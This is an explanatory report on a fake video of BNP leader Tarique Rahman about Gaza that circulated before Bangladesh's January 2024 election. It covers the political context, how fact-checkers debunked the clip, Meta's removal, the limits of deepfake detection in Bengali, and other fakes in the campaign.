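# The deepfake of Tarique Rahman on Gaza before Bangladesh's 2024 election

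## Bangladesh's politics and the Gaza war in late 2023

In early December 2023, about a month before Bangladesh's general election of 7 January 2024, a fake video of Tarique Rahman, the exiled leader of the main opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), circulated on Facebook. In it, he appeared to tell his followers to keep quiet about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Fact-checkers and outside analysts judged the video false, and nobody has established who made it. The BNP was boycotting the election, and police had arrested thousands of its members. Government ministers had spent weeks accusing the party of saying nothing about the war in Gaza because it feared the Americans.

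Four terms for misleading media recur in this case. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Tarique Rahman Announced BB-Approved 18,300 Taka Investment Scheme*, from the Bangladeshi fact-checker Rumor Scanner, describes a simple later example in which someone used AI to lay new audio over an old video of Rahman. A cheapfake misleads through ordinary editing, without AI. Munmun's *Not Tarique Rahman, Khaleda Zia’s remarks were about Ershad* describes a clip that joined remarks Rahman's mother made at two different times, so that her words about a former president seemed to be about her son. An AI avatar is a synthetic presenter, offered by a commercial service, that speaks whatever text the customer types. A photocard is a picture with a quotation and a news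 outlet's logo. The format is common for news on Bangladeshi Facebook and easy to forge.

### The parties and the boycott

Rahman inherited his place in the BNP. His father Ziaur Rahman, a military officer who became president, founded the party in 1978, and his mother Khaleda Zia led it for more than thirty years and served three times as prime minister. Rahman had never held public office. He had lived in London since 2008 and ran the party from there as acting chairman, while courts in Bangladesh convicted him of corruption, money laundering and other offences. He and the party called the convictions politically motivated, according to Michigan Public's *A historic election in Bangladesh brings BNP to power* (2026).

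Sheikh Hasina and her party, the Awami League, had governed since 2009. Their central quarrel with the BNP was over who should run elections. Bangladesh once required a nonpartisan caretaker administration to take over three months before a vote. In 2011, after a Supreme Court ruling, the Awami League's majority in parliament abolished that system, and the BNP has wanted it back ever since. At least a year before the 2024 election, the BNP announced that it would boycott unless Hasina resigned and a neutral administration took charge. This account of the dispute comes from the *NDI/IRI Joint Technical Assessment Mission (TAM) Final Report* (2024), by two American democracy institutes that sent a joint team to study election violence.

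On 28 October 2023 a large BNP rally in Dhaka turned into a street battle in which opposition activists fought police and Awami League supporters. Each side blamed the other for starting it. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2023), published four weeks later, reported that almost 10,000 opposition activists had been arrested since that day and that at least 16 people had died, including two police officers. NDI and IRI later cited reports of more than 20,000 arrests. Police also sealed the BNP's offices as a crime scene. Those they arrested included Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir, the BNP's secretary general, who usually spoke for it inside the country, and Amir Khasru Mahmud Chowdhury, a member of its standing committee.

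Because the BNP boycotted the January election, the contest was mostly between Awami League candidates and independents, many of whom also belonged to the Awami League. More than 100 BNP members reportedly stood anyway, as independents or for other parties, but a fake of Rahman could take few votes from the BNP itself. It could plausibly damage the boycott, which depended on people accepting the BNP as the principled side. This is an inference that calls for caution, because The Diplomat's *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* argued that public opinion had long ceased to matter to the government, and found the government's reasons for spreading disinformation unclear.

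Rahman's statements were also unusually hard to find in Bangladesh. In January 2015 a lawyer tied to the Awami League petitioned the High Court to stop the media from carrying them, arguing that he was a fugitive. The court lifted its ban only in August 2024, according to Prothom Alo's *HC lifts ban on publishing Tarique Rahman's statements in media*. In late August 2023 the telecommunications regulator's lawyer told the court that officials had begun removing his statements from Facebook and YouTube too, according to The Financial Express' *BTRC starts removing Tarique's speeches from social media* (2023). Newspapers still summarised what he posted, but a Bangladeshi who saw a clip of Rahman in December 2023 probably had less genuine footage to compare it with than voters usually have of a party leader.

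A student-led uprising drove Hasina out of the country in August 2024. In November 2025, a Bangladeshi court sentenced her to death for crimes against humanity linked to the uprising, a verdict she rejects. Judges overturned Rahman's convictions, and he returned to Bangladesh in December 2025. He took office as prime minister on 17 February 2026 (Geo News, *Tarique Rahman sworn in as Bangladesh's PM after landslide election victory*, 2026).

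### American pressure for a fair vote

The United States had been pressing Hasina's government for two years. In December 2021 it imposed sanctions on the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police force, and on seven current and former officials. It also did not invite Bangladesh to two Democracy Summits, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In May 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Washington would refuse visas to Bangladeshis who undermined the election. A State Department spokesman described the policy in BenarNews' *US to deny visas to Bangladeshis who ‘undermine democratic elections’* as a signal to the military, the security forces and the judiciary. By September the department was applying it to people from law enforcement, the ruling party and the opposition, whom it did not name, according to The Daily Star's *Undermining Fair Polls*.

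The policy applied to both sides on paper, but the American demand for a free election was close to what the BNP was asking for, and Awami League politicians treated the United States as the BNP's sponsor. Human Rights Watch reported that in early November some of them repeatedly threatened to beat or kill the American ambassador, Peter Haas. The party's general secretary condemned the threats, and Hasina told members to leave diplomats alone.

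The Gaza war put the BNP in a bind. The foreign power whose pressure helped it most at home was also Israel's main backer.

### Sympathy for Palestinians

Bangladesh has a large Muslim majority, and until 2021 its passports were valid for every country "except Israel". After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its assault on Gaza, groups from nearly every part of Bangladeshi politics protested. MEMRI is a partisan media monitor, but its *Reactions In Bangladesh To Hamas Attack In Israel* (2023) draws on Bangladeshi newspapers. It lists marches in the first days by the religious party Islami Andolan Bangladesh, the Communist Party, the youth wing of another left-wing party and students at several universities. Secular figures also spoke out. The Daily Star's *Gaza humanitarian crisis* carried a statement of concern by 27 prominent citizens, and the heads of six leading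 chambers of commerce condemned a "massacre" in The Financial Express' *BD businesses condemn massacre of Palestinians*. A politician could not win over any sizeable group of voters by seeming unsympathetic to Gaza.

The government's first response was mild. Its foreign ministry urged "both Israelis and Palestinians" to show restraint and called for a ceasefire. Hasan Mahmud, the information minister and a joint general secretary of the Awami League, said the government opposed the killing of civilians on either side. Official language hardened within two weeks. On 19 October, Hasina announced a day of state mourning after a deadly blast at a Gaza hospital, which she blamed on Israel. On 30 October, parliament adopted a motion condemning the Israeli attacks. The Awami League kept using the cause after the election. In May 2024, its student wing led thousands of marchers through the universities,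 as ABC News reported in *Activists in Bangladesh march through universities to demand end to Israel-Hamas war*.

Accusing rivals of being soft on Israel was an established tactic, and the BNP had used it too. In May 2021, during an earlier round of Israeli airstrikes, the government dropped the "except Israel" wording from passports. Fakhrul called a press conference to reaffirm his party's support for Palestine and accused the Awami League of appeasing foreign powers to cling to office. He also cited an Al Jazeera investigative report that the government had bought Israeli spying equipment through a third country. According to Dhaka Tribune's *BNP* (2021), he complained that the government had responded to the bombing with only "a simple statement".

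### The accusation of silence

On 8 October 2023, the day after the Hamas attack, a Facebook page named "Take Back Bangladesh" posted a fake photocard bearing the logo of The Daily Star, the country's best-known English-language daily. The card quoted Fakhrul as saying, after a supposed meeting with Ambassador Haas, that "demanding peace in Palestine is not on our agenda" and that the party was focused entirely on its "one-point demand", the removal of the government. Other pages, profiles and groups shared it. The newspaper's fact-check, *Photocard with Mirza Fakhrul's comment on Palestine is fake*, found no such statement in any outlet and no news of a meeting with Haas that day, and confirmed that the paper had not made the card. It named the page but not the people running it.

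The story that the BNP was indifferent to Palestine was circulating before enough time had passed to call the party silent. The card also combined the elements that the December video would reuse: a BNP leader, the Americans, and the abandonment of Palestinians for the sake of the party's campaign. In *Dissemination of disinformation in the recent Israel-Hamas conflict*, written for the fact-checking site Dismislab, Abrar records another invented statement from the same weeks, in which Fakhrul protested against "terrorist attacks" by Hamas. The card presented him as indifferent to Palestine and the statement presented him as hostile to Hamas, both unpopular positions in Bangladesh.

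Ministers then made the charge in person. On Sunday 15 October 2023, Hasan Mahmud told an Awami League meeting near the port city of Chattogram that the BNP had taken Israel's side by keeping quiet. The state news agency, BSS, covered the speech in *BNP takes Israel's side keeping mum on Palestine issue* (2023). An undated report of the same speech in Dhaka Courier has the stronger wording that the silence "proved their support for Israel". Mahmud added that when reporters asked Fakhrul about the war, he had replied that the party had too many other problems to discuss it. That sounds much like the forged card, though nothing shows that Mahmud got it from there, and the BSS report does not say when or where Fakhrul was supposed to have said it.

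Over the next few days the minister became more specific about the BNP's motive. On 16 October he said the party kept quiet because "a bigger power might be unhappy", according to The Business Standard's *BNP's movement has no public support* (2023). On 19 October he said it was silent "in fear of annoying their foreign boss", according to Business Insider Bangladesh's *BNP will see its destruction from Oct 28* (2023). Hasina made a similar claim that day, saying of the BNP and its allies that many had stayed silent for fear of upsetting those who commit such attacks, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *PM slams BNP's silence about Israeli attack on Palestine* (2023). Rashid Askari, a former university vice-chancellor friendly to the government, made the American link explicit in a Dhaka Tribune opinion piece, *Gaza's agony and BNP’s political tightrope* (2023), reading the silence as tacit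 support for American "and, consequently, Israeli interests". Lawmakers repeated the attack on the BNP during the debate of 30 October, according to BSS's *Condemnation on brutal Israeli attack on Palestinian people adopted in parliament* (2023).

By the end of October, the prime minister and a senior colleague had both publicly offered an explanation for why the BNP was quiet. In the fake video, Rahman appears to give the same explanation. This overlap does not show that anyone in government made the video, since a forger with any allegiance or none could have taken the script from the newspapers.

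Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate who was long at odds with Hasina and who led the interim government after her fall, was a target as well as the BNP. Also in October 2023, a website called Bangla Insider reported that Grameen America, an organisation linked to Yunus, had given 10 million dollars to Israel. On social media the sum became 1,000 crore taka (ten billion), roughly nine times as much at the exchange rate of the time. Bangla Insider had cited a statement by Israel's foreign ministry, but the ministry told Rumor Scanner that it had made no such announcement, and the fact-checkers found no evidence of any donation. The rumour came back in April 2025, when a preacher repeated it and Yunus's press office issued the rebuttal reported in Views Bangladesh's *The claim that Professor Yunus gave money to Israel is false*.

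### What the BNP had said

Taken literally, the charge of silence was false. Rahman posted about the war on Twitter on 9 October, two days after it began and six days before Hasan Mahmud's speech. According to Dhaka Tribune's *Gaza siege* (2023), the fullest account of the party's position that October, he condemned the conflict and called on the United Nations, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and world leaders to settle it through diplomacy. The post was similar in substance to the foreign ministry's first statement.

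The BNP issued no separate statement, and its leaders defended that choice when the newspaper asked. Khasru said there was no room for further reaction once the party's head had spoken. Another member of the standing committee, Selima Rahman, said, "There is no need to take a side." Colleagues said that the BNP was a liberal democratic party, not a religious one, and that the subject called for caution. In 2021, Fakhrul had mocked the government for stopping at a simple statement, and his own party had now done no more than that.

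There is little evidence about the BNP's motive. One mid-level BNP figure, speaking anonymously to Dhaka Tribune, said that Fakhrul or the foreign affairs committee would normally comment on such events, and that he believed the top leadership was "aligning with Western policy". His view of his superiors gives the ministers' suspicion some support, but it doesn't show that Rahman ordered the party to keep quiet. The charge was exaggerated, but it worked because the BNP had been cautious and, needing American goodwill, had an obvious reason to be.

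On 24 March 2024, Fakhrul told foreign diplomats at a fast-breaking dinner that the world must "stop this genocide". Dhaka Tribune's *BNP breaks silence on Gaza conflict, calls for measures to stop genocide* (2024) presented his remarks as the party's first on the war, although the newspaper had described Rahman's tweet the previous October. Three days after the dinner, Hasan Mahmud, by then foreign minister, still maintained that the BNP had not uttered "a single word", as quoted in The Business Standard's *BNP, Jamaat become friends of Israel*.

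In early December 2023 the party would have found it hard to correct anyone, because Fakhrul and Khasru were in jail and the court ban still covered Rahman's statements. On 4 December, at about the time the fake video was spreading, Hasan Mahmud met the Palestinian ambassador in Dhaka. He told reporters afterwards that people who stayed silent over the killing had lost the right to talk about human rights, according to Bangladesh Pratidin's *Palestine envoy meets information minister* (2023).

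## The video, its spread and its debunking in December 2023

The deepfake of Rahman began spreading on Facebook around the time Hasan Mahmud met the Palestinian ambassador. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet with a team in Bangladesh, wrote just after the January election that the clip "went viral early December". It gave no exact date or number of views or shares, so the clip could have had thousands of viewers or millions. Nobody has publicly identified the account that first posted it.

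The first firm date is Sunday 10 December, when Rumor Scanner published a fact-check of a statement attributed to Rahman about the BNP's position on Israel and Palestine. A record of it survives in CIMPLE Explorer (2023), a database of fact-checks developed at EURECOM, a French research institute. The record lists Rahman, the BNP and Facebook as its subjects but does not mention a video. Rumor Scanner was probably checking the clip, since the speaker, topic, platform and timing fit, but it could have been checking a written post or a photocard with the same message.

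The story reached an international audience four days later, when Parkin's *Deepfakes for $24 a month* in the Financial Times described the clip as one of several pieces of AI-generated disinformation in the campaign. A BNP spokesman quoted in The Business Standard's *BNP claims acting chairman's speech distorted by using AI* gave the article's date as 14 December. Dhaka Tribune published a summary for English-language readers in Bangladesh the next evening, in *Bangladesh grapples with deepfakes ahead of polls* (2023), and The Manila Times reprinted the article in full on 18 December, less than three weeks before the vote.

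By then Meta, which owns Facebook, had taken the clip down. Parkin wrote that Meta removed it after he contacted the company for comment, and his article already described the clip as gone. BOOM, however, reported that Meta removed it after the article appeared. Parkin's account is better supported, because he made the inquiry himself and Dhaka Tribune was repeating his version by 15 December. BOOM may have meant other clips in the article, since The Diplomat also wrote that the videos disappeared or became hard to find after publication. Parkin did not date his inquiry, so the Rahman clip may have been up for anywhere from a few days to nearly two weeks.

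### What Rahman appeared to say

Nobody seems to have published a transcript, and accounts of the message differ slightly. In Parkin's version, the video showed Rahman suggesting that the party "keep quiet" about Gaza so as not to displease the United States. BOOM wrote that he urged people not to criticise Israel's bombardment. The Bengali claim in the CIMPLE record is stronger, stating that the BNP is supporting Israel, not Palestine, to keep the United States happy. Ali's article in The Nation, *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?* (2024), described the video as an argument for staying silent to placate Washington. This is close to Parkin's version, but Ali cited the Financial Times investigation, so his article is weak independent confirmation.

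Parkin and BOOM agree that the clip was about silence, but differ on whether Rahman was addressing his party or the public. Support for Israel is a much more serious charge than silence. Fact-checkers usually record a claim as people are sharing it, so one likely explanation is that users posted the clip with a caption harsher than the words in it. Hasan Mahmud had similarly argued in October that the BNP's silence put it on Israel's side.

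The clip also appeared to support the government's accusation, because the BNP's leader seemed to confess to a motive that ministers had only been guessing at.

The confession's believability would have depended partly on its setting, which none of these accounts describes. A politician might conceivably tell party workers on a call that he was abandoning Gaza to please a foreign power, but he would hardly say so in a public speech. After the election, the BNP spokesman, Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, said that Rahman kept in touch with leaders and activists over Zoom, and complained that forgers were altering one of his Zoom speeches. People used to seeing their leader over a video link may have been more forgiving of a blurred mouth or a flat voice. This is speculation, and nothing shows that the December clip imitated a Zoom call.

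### Who judged it false, and on what grounds

BOOM credited FactWatch, a Bangladeshi fact-checking outlet, with finding that the video was a deepfake. The web address of an article by Rumor Scanner, another fact-checking organisation, ends with the words "is not real". Parkin consulted the Tech Global Institute, a think tank, and Witness, a non-profit that works on video and human rights. Both concluded that AI had probably generated the video.

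Their hedge is about how the clip was made. Parkin did not hedge about whether Rahman said the words. He called the video fake and wrote that it "falsely purports" to show Rahman. Rumor Scanner also denied that the statement was real, without mentioning the technology. If the two outside groups were wrong about AI, the clip would still be false, but it would be a cheapfake, perhaps made by cutting up a real speech.

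The CIMPLE record lists the item's veracity as "not verifiable", which appears to be the database's own category. This conflicts with the verdict in the web address of Rumor Scanner's fact-check, and the fact-checkers' own words are the better guide to what they found.

None of the published accounts of these verdicts explains how they were reached. They identify no original footage and describe no fault in the lip movements or the voice. Other checks of BNP fakes give much more detail. When Toma examined a clip of the party's youth leader Rashed Iqbal Khan for Dismislab, she traced the picture to one he had uploaded to Facebook on 21 February and identified the commercial tool that had animated it. In its later check of the fake investment advert, Rumor Scanner found a video on Rahman's own Facebook page that partly matched the altered one. Parkin's article named the software behind two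 other clips, but none for the Gaza video.

Sumon Rahman, a fact-checker and media researcher at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told BOOM that deepfakes are difficult to debunk because they are untraceable. With a cheapfake, a fact-checker can often find the original recording and compare it with the altered one. But a forger who uses AI can start from a still photograph, or generate a voice that never existed in any recording, so there may be no original to find.

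The court ban on Rahman's statements would also have made the clip harder to check. The Daily Star debunked the photocard about Fakhrul in October partly by noting that no news outlet had carried the quotation. A lack of coverage is weaker evidence in Rahman's case, because the courts had forbidden the media to report his words. Fact-checkers could still compare the clip with his public post of 9 October about the war, which makes an order to keep quiet less likely but can't rule one out.

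Witness was unusually well equipped to judge such a video. It says it launched a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect journalists and others with forensic specialists. The project's manager told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that a network of about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips in the pilot year. But Parkin did not mention this network, and Bangladesh is not among the seven countries Witness later listed as examples of where it had helped. Witness may have based its verdict on the Rahman clip on a full forensic analysis or on a quick look by one staff member.

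The evidence that the video was false is still strong. Four organisations rejected either the clip or the same claim, and the BNP was asking Meta to remove videos of this kind. AI probably produced the video, but this is less certain, and there is no published analysis that outsiders could use to check it.

### Detecting fakes in Bengali

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, a former Meta executive who founded the Tech Global Institute, told Parkin that a lack of reliable detection tools was a primary obstacle to identifying such material. She said off-the-shelf products were particularly poor with content in languages other than English. Such detectors are trained on many real and fake recordings to recognise the traces that synthesis leaves. A detector trained mostly on English speech may mistake ordinary features of Bengali for signs of forgery, or miss the real signs.

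Later research gives her some support. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) tested leading detectors, trained mostly on English, on fake speech in South-East Asian languages. The detectors failed to adapt, primarily because of differences between the languages, but improved with further training. The study did not cover Bengali, a South Asian language, so it supports her only by analogy.

The language gap looks smaller in *AT-ADD* (2026), a public challenge for audio detectors. The organisers compared results for 58 languages, grouped by how many recordings of each they had given entrants for training and development. Their score gives equal weight to real and fake recordings, and 100 per cent is perfect. The five best systems averaged 81.7 per cent on languages with fewer than 100 recordings and 86.8 per cent on those with at least 1,000. For the winning system, the difference was under two points.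 Diya was describing commercial products in 2023, while these were the best research systems of 2026, so her point may have been right at the time but matter less now.

Researchers were still putting together basic Bengali data for training deepfake detectors well after the election. *BanglaFake* (2025), which contains 12,260 real utterances and 13,260 synthetic ones, appeared about a year and a half after the Rahman clip.

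Detectors might not have judged the video much more reliably if Rahman had been speaking English. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. On the 173 videos, some real and some fake, no academic or government tool scored above 73.67 per cent, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation of real from fake scores 100. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled. Most of the videos were short and of low resolution, and platforms had compressed many of them, which tends to destroy the fine detail that a detector needs. A clip circulating on Facebook in Bangladesh would probably have had the same defects.

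Bengali speakers could also judge the voice by ear, which was probably more reliable in 2023 than it is now. In *BanglaBox*, Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) present a system that imitates a voice in Bangladeshi Bengali from a sample, without retraining on that speaker, and comes close to natural speech. They knew of no earlier open system that could do this for the Bangladeshi variety. In 2023, a forger would have had to use a commercial service, a tool designed for other speech or a human mimic. Nobody has said which of these, if any, supplied the voice in the clip.

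### Meta's response

AKM Wahiduzzaman, a BNP official, told Parkin that the party had asked Meta to take down such videos, but that "most of the time they don't bother to reply". He was talking about these fakes in general, and Parkin did not say whether the BNP had reported the Gaza clip. Parkin quoted no answer from Meta to Wahiduzzaman's complaint. He did report that the clip was still on Facebook when he asked about it and that Meta then removed it.

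Meta seems to have already had a rule that covered the video. In *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?*, a January 2024 Thomson Reuters Foundation story published in The Christian Science Monitor, the company said it tried to take down synthetic content, above all videos, that could deceive people who would not notice the manipulation. A fake video of an opposition leader giving a damaging order easily fits that description. Meta more likely failed to notice the clip or to act on complaints about it.

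There were two explanations for why platforms were slow in countries like Bangladesh. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, managing director of the Bangladeshi media research firm Digitally Right, told Parkin that a platform's attention to a country depends on the country's importance as a market. Diya likewise thought the companies took the problem less seriously outside the West. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the advocacy group Access Now blamed governments as well, telling the Thomson Reuters Foundation that companies were holding back because new laws in India, Indonesia and Bangladesh let the authorities penalise platforms over content. For this clip, neglect seems the better explanation. A company afraid of offending Hasina's government by removing an attack on her opponent would probably have hesitated when a journalist called, and Meta apparently did not.

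The telecommunications regulator, which had been getting Rahman's genuine statements taken off social media since August, did not answer Parkin's questions about what it was doing to control misinformation. Nothing shows that it knew of the fake and chose to leave it up, but a foreign newspaper, rather than the regulator, prompted the video's removal.

The safeguards that the big platforms were announcing at the time would have missed the clip. In November 2023, Meta said it would require political campaigns to disclose the use of AI in their adverts, and Google had already announced a similar policy. Diya told Parkin that such rules would have little effect in countries such as Bangladesh, where adverts make up a smaller part of political communication. The Rahman video fits her argument, since Parkin described it as posted on Facebook and none of the accounts mentions paid promotion. A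 disclosure rule also depends on honesty, and whoever forged Rahman's words had good reason not to label them.

Meta later extended its labelling to ordinary posts, with limited success in Bangladesh. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam followed 21 Facebook pages and profiles in the first half of January 2026, before that year's election. The accounts posted 576 AI-generated videos, and 60 per cent of the AI content had no label. Meta's labels appeared in the main Facebook app but not in Facebook Lite or on a computer.

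### Reach and belief

Taking down a post does not correct it for people who have already watched it, and copies can remain online. Fakes of two female BNP politicians from the same campaign kept circulating after fact-checkers had debunked them, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation. It is not known whether copies of the Gaza clip also kept circulating. The corrections may also have reached a different audience from the video, because the newspaper coverage was in English and the claim that Rumor Scanner checked was in Bengali.

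Nobody measured how many viewers believed the clip. Sayeed Al-Zaman, a Bangladeshi researcher, told Ali that over 60 per cent of people who encounter online disinformation are susceptible to believing it, but that general figure can't be applied to a particular video. Participants interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) described little awareness of how people make deepfakes or how to check them. One, an NGO worker who had travelled around the country, said most people did not know that deepfakes could exist. If that was still true by the time of the study, many people who saw the clip in December 2023 probably had no particular reason to suspect it was fake.

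Comments under the post might have shown how viewers received the Rahman clip, but nobody published an analysis of them before Meta removed it. In *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, Aman used comments to judge the reception of two other deepfakes, from the eve of the vote, and found replies such as "Good news" from people who had apparently taken the videos as real.

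## Other AI content in the campaign, and how much there was

Besides the Gaza clip, fact-checkers and journalists found a handful of AI fakes between the summer of 2023 and polling day. Most used software to make a still photograph appear to speak. The makers rarely took much care, and one left the tool's logo on the screen.

### Fakes of the opposition and an invented newsreader

On 30 July 2023 a video surfaced on Facebook that seemed to show Nipun Roy Chowdhury, a member of the BNP's central executive committee, in a scene from a web series. Toma, in *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, found that the woman in the original was the Indian actress Sohini Sarkar. Somebody had put Roy Chowdhury's face over hers. A face swap, unlike a talking photograph, is made from existing footage, which a fact-checker may be able to find.

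The Christian Science Monitor mentions a fake video of Roy in a swimming pool, which may be the same clip, and one of Rumin Farhana, another BNP politician, in a bikini. The Farhana video caused outrage, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). "They trust whatever they see on Facebook," Farhana told the agency. Neither account describes a political statement in either clip. The clips were apparently meant to humiliate two women in a conservative country, and could do so even if viewers suspected they were fake.

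The clip of Rashed Iqbal Khan, acting president of the BNP's student wing, circulated at about the same time. In it, he appeared to say that he was 47, presumably to mock the BNP for having a middle-aged student leader. Official records give his birth year as 1987, which made him about 36, and he told an interviewer that he had finished secondary school in 2005. Toma easily identified the software because the video still carried the logo of D-ID, an Israeli company whose product turns a photograph into a talking figure.

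D-ID told Parkin that its guidelines forbade using the technology for disinformation and that it was "taking measures to block the user" for breaching its terms. The reply implies that the company could identify the customer who made the clip, though Parkin's article does not name them. D-ID acted months after the video had circulated.

In September, BD Politico, an online news outlet, posted a video on X in which a newsreader for "World News" accused American diplomats of interfering in Bangladesh's election and blamed them for political violence. Pictures of rioting ran between his remarks. The newsreader was "Edward", one of the stock AI avatars that the Los Angeles company HeyGen offers for as little as $24 a month. Parkin pointed out that Edward also appears in HeyGen's promotional material. HeyGen, X and BD Politico did not answer his questions.

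The deception was in the video's setting, which made a Bangladeshi outlet's attack on the United States look like the judgement of a foreign broadcaster. The video impersonated no particular real person, so there was no victim to issue a denial, and much of the script was opinion. Both make it harder for a fact-checker to rebut than a false quotation.

### A police chief calls for a boycott

All these fakes hurt the BNP or the Americans. An exception began circulating on 5 January 2024, two days before the vote. In it, Harun-or-Rashid, head of the Dhaka police's detective branch, appeared to call Sheikh Hasina a liar and tell people to stay away from the polling stations. The caption said Hasina had once called for a boycott herself and was now having opponents arrested for doing the same.

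Rumor Scanner's *Deep Fake Video Claims DB Chief Harunor Rashid Advised Against Going* explains how the fact-checkers exposed the video. They ran a reverse image search on a frame and found a photograph on Harun's official Facebook page in which he wore the same clothes. He wore nothing similar in his recent videos, and no news outlet had reported the remark. CIMPLE Explorer (2024) dates the article to 7 January, so the correction came out on polling day.

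Few viewers can have believed that Harun, a serving police chief, would say this on camera. The clip's maker may have meant it as satire, but the people sharing it used it as a straightforward appeal to boycott. Its content at least shows that AI fakes did not come only from people who wanted the election to go smoothly.

### The two false withdrawals

The last two known deepfakes of the campaign targeted independent candidates for parliament in northern Bangladesh, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2. In each video, the candidate appeared to announce her withdrawal and ask her supporters to vote for a rival.

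In both seats the main rival came from the Jatiya Party, a smaller party that had often shared out seats with the Awami League. The Business Standard's *JaPa wins just 11 of 26 conceded seats from AL* explains that the Awami League had conceded 26 seats to it for this election, and these were two of them. With the Awami League not contesting the seats and the BNP boycotting the election, an independent was the Jatiya Party candidate's main opponent. The Financial Express listed Begum among four former BNP leaders in Bogura who took out nomination papers despite the boycott.

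Aman, who reviewed the election's disinformation for Dismislab, found that both clips used still images, computer-generated voices and remarkably similar wording. A Facebook page called Gaibandha Gazette circulated the Nigar video, and one called Bornil Bogura circulated the Begum video. Both pages were launched on the same day. The similar scripts, shared method and shared launch date suggest a single maker or client, but they don't show who it was. The two Jatiya Party candidates stood to gain, but that is not evidence that either knew about the videos.

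The Nigar clip is the better documented of the two. In *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso quotes a caption in which she withdraws out of respect for "the decision of the honorable Prime Minister". The wording was clever because the Awami League had nominated a candidate in Gaibandha-1 and then withdrawn the nomination under its deal with the Jatiya Party. A voter who knew of the deal could easily imagine Hasina asking Nigar to step aside too.

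The execution was poorer. Raso noticed that the lips did not match the words and the voice was nothing like Nigar's. The picture came from her Facebook profile. Her two genuine pages, which had about 4,000 and 6,500 likes, posted denials and photographs of her touring polling stations. The fake also appeared on an impostor page in her name, which had four likes. According to The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook*, that page and its copy of the video were gone by the time the newspaper reported on them.

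Sources give different dates for the videos. BOOM wrote that both emerged on Saturday 6 January, the eve of the vote. Raso and The Daily Star place the Nigar video on polling day, and Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* says that it went viral that morning. These accounts are compatible if somebody posted the video late on Saturday and most people saw it on Sunday. Either way, the timing was the most dangerous thing about it, because voters had to believe the false announcement of a withdrawal only until the polls closed, and the candidates had a few hours to reach them with a denial.

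Nigar won with 66,149 votes against 43,491 for Shamim Haider Patwari, the sitting member endorsed in the fake, according to the Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024). BOOM reported that Begum lost to Shariful Islam Jinnah by fewer than 3,000 votes, and that it may be impossible to work out how the video affected her total.

The results in Gaibandha and Bogura do not show whether the fake had an effect in either place. Begum lost so narrowly in Bogura that about 1,500 of her supporters switching to Jinnah, or about 3,000 staying at home, would have been enough to decide the race. Either number is plausible, since the two constituencies had some 720,000 voters between them. But the margin shows only that a small effect could have mattered. To tell whether there was one, researchers would need to know how many of Begum's supporters saw the clip before voting, how many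 believed it and what they then did. Neither BOOM nor Aman had these figures. Jinnah was also a sitting member with no Awami League opponent, and he might have won narrowly without the clip.

Nigar's victory doesn't show whether the video had an effect either. She may have lost thousands of votes to it and won anyway, the rapid denials may have worked, or hardly anyone may have seen it. The approving comments under the clip are also weak evidence that people believed it, since Patwari's supporters would have had reason to write them whether they did or not.

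Other candidates were also the subject of false withdrawal claims, made without AI. Aman records an independent elsewhere in Bogura who said that hackers had used his Facebook account to announce his withdrawal. He complained to the police and called a press conference. In Naogaon-5, a fake account published a card in which an independent withdrew and endorsed the Awami League's candidate. In Chattagram-8, a forger used a photocard of the broadcaster DBC News for the same purpose. Begum also complained of a fake account that spread word of her withdrawal, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the video. Chakma (2026) describes rival fake withdrawals from February 2026, one of them an AI video.

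### A spliced speech in paid adverts

A cheapfake of Khaleda Zia, Rahman's mother, probably circulated for longer than any of these deepfakes. In the 19-second clip, she seems to say that her family is in turmoil and that both her son and his wife want power. Raso, in *Fact-Checked thrice, distorted video still spreads on Facebook via Ads*, traces it to a speech she gave at a London hotel on 1 November 2015. Somebody had cut separate passages from the speech and joined them.

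The clip had circulated every year since 2018. BOOM debunked it in November 2021, FactWatch did so a month later, and Rumor Scanner followed in 2022. All three were outside fact-checkers for Facebook. In 2023, a page called Bornil Nobabgonj paid to promote the video as an advert from 26 November to 1 December, about when the fake of Rahman on Gaza was starting to spread. The advert had between 70,000 and 80,000 impressions. Raso takes this to mean that 70,000 to 80,000 people saw it, but the number was probably lower, since the same person can see an advert several times.

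The page's name resembles that of Bornil Bogura, which circulated the Begum deepfake. This may be a coincidence, because "Bornil" is an ordinary Bengali word for "colourful".

None of the published accounts of the campaign's deepfakes gives a comparable audience figure, so it isn't possible to say that the Khaleda Zia clip reached more people. The forger had little need for AI. The voice was really hers, so no synthetic sound could reveal the forgery. Facebook sold paid promotion for the clip even after three corrections had been published. Better deepfake detection would not have helped, because the company's own partners had already identified the forgery.

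### Counting the fakes

Researcher Sumon Rahman led the most systematic count, which FactWatch published on 4 February 2024 (Rahman, Dip and colleagues, 2024). His team gathered 200 fact-checks that FactWatch, AFP, BOOM's Bangladesh team and Rumor Scanner had written between 15 November 2023, when the Election Commission announced the election schedule, and polling day. Many covered the same posts, so removing duplicates left 157 distinct items, nearly all of them from Facebook.

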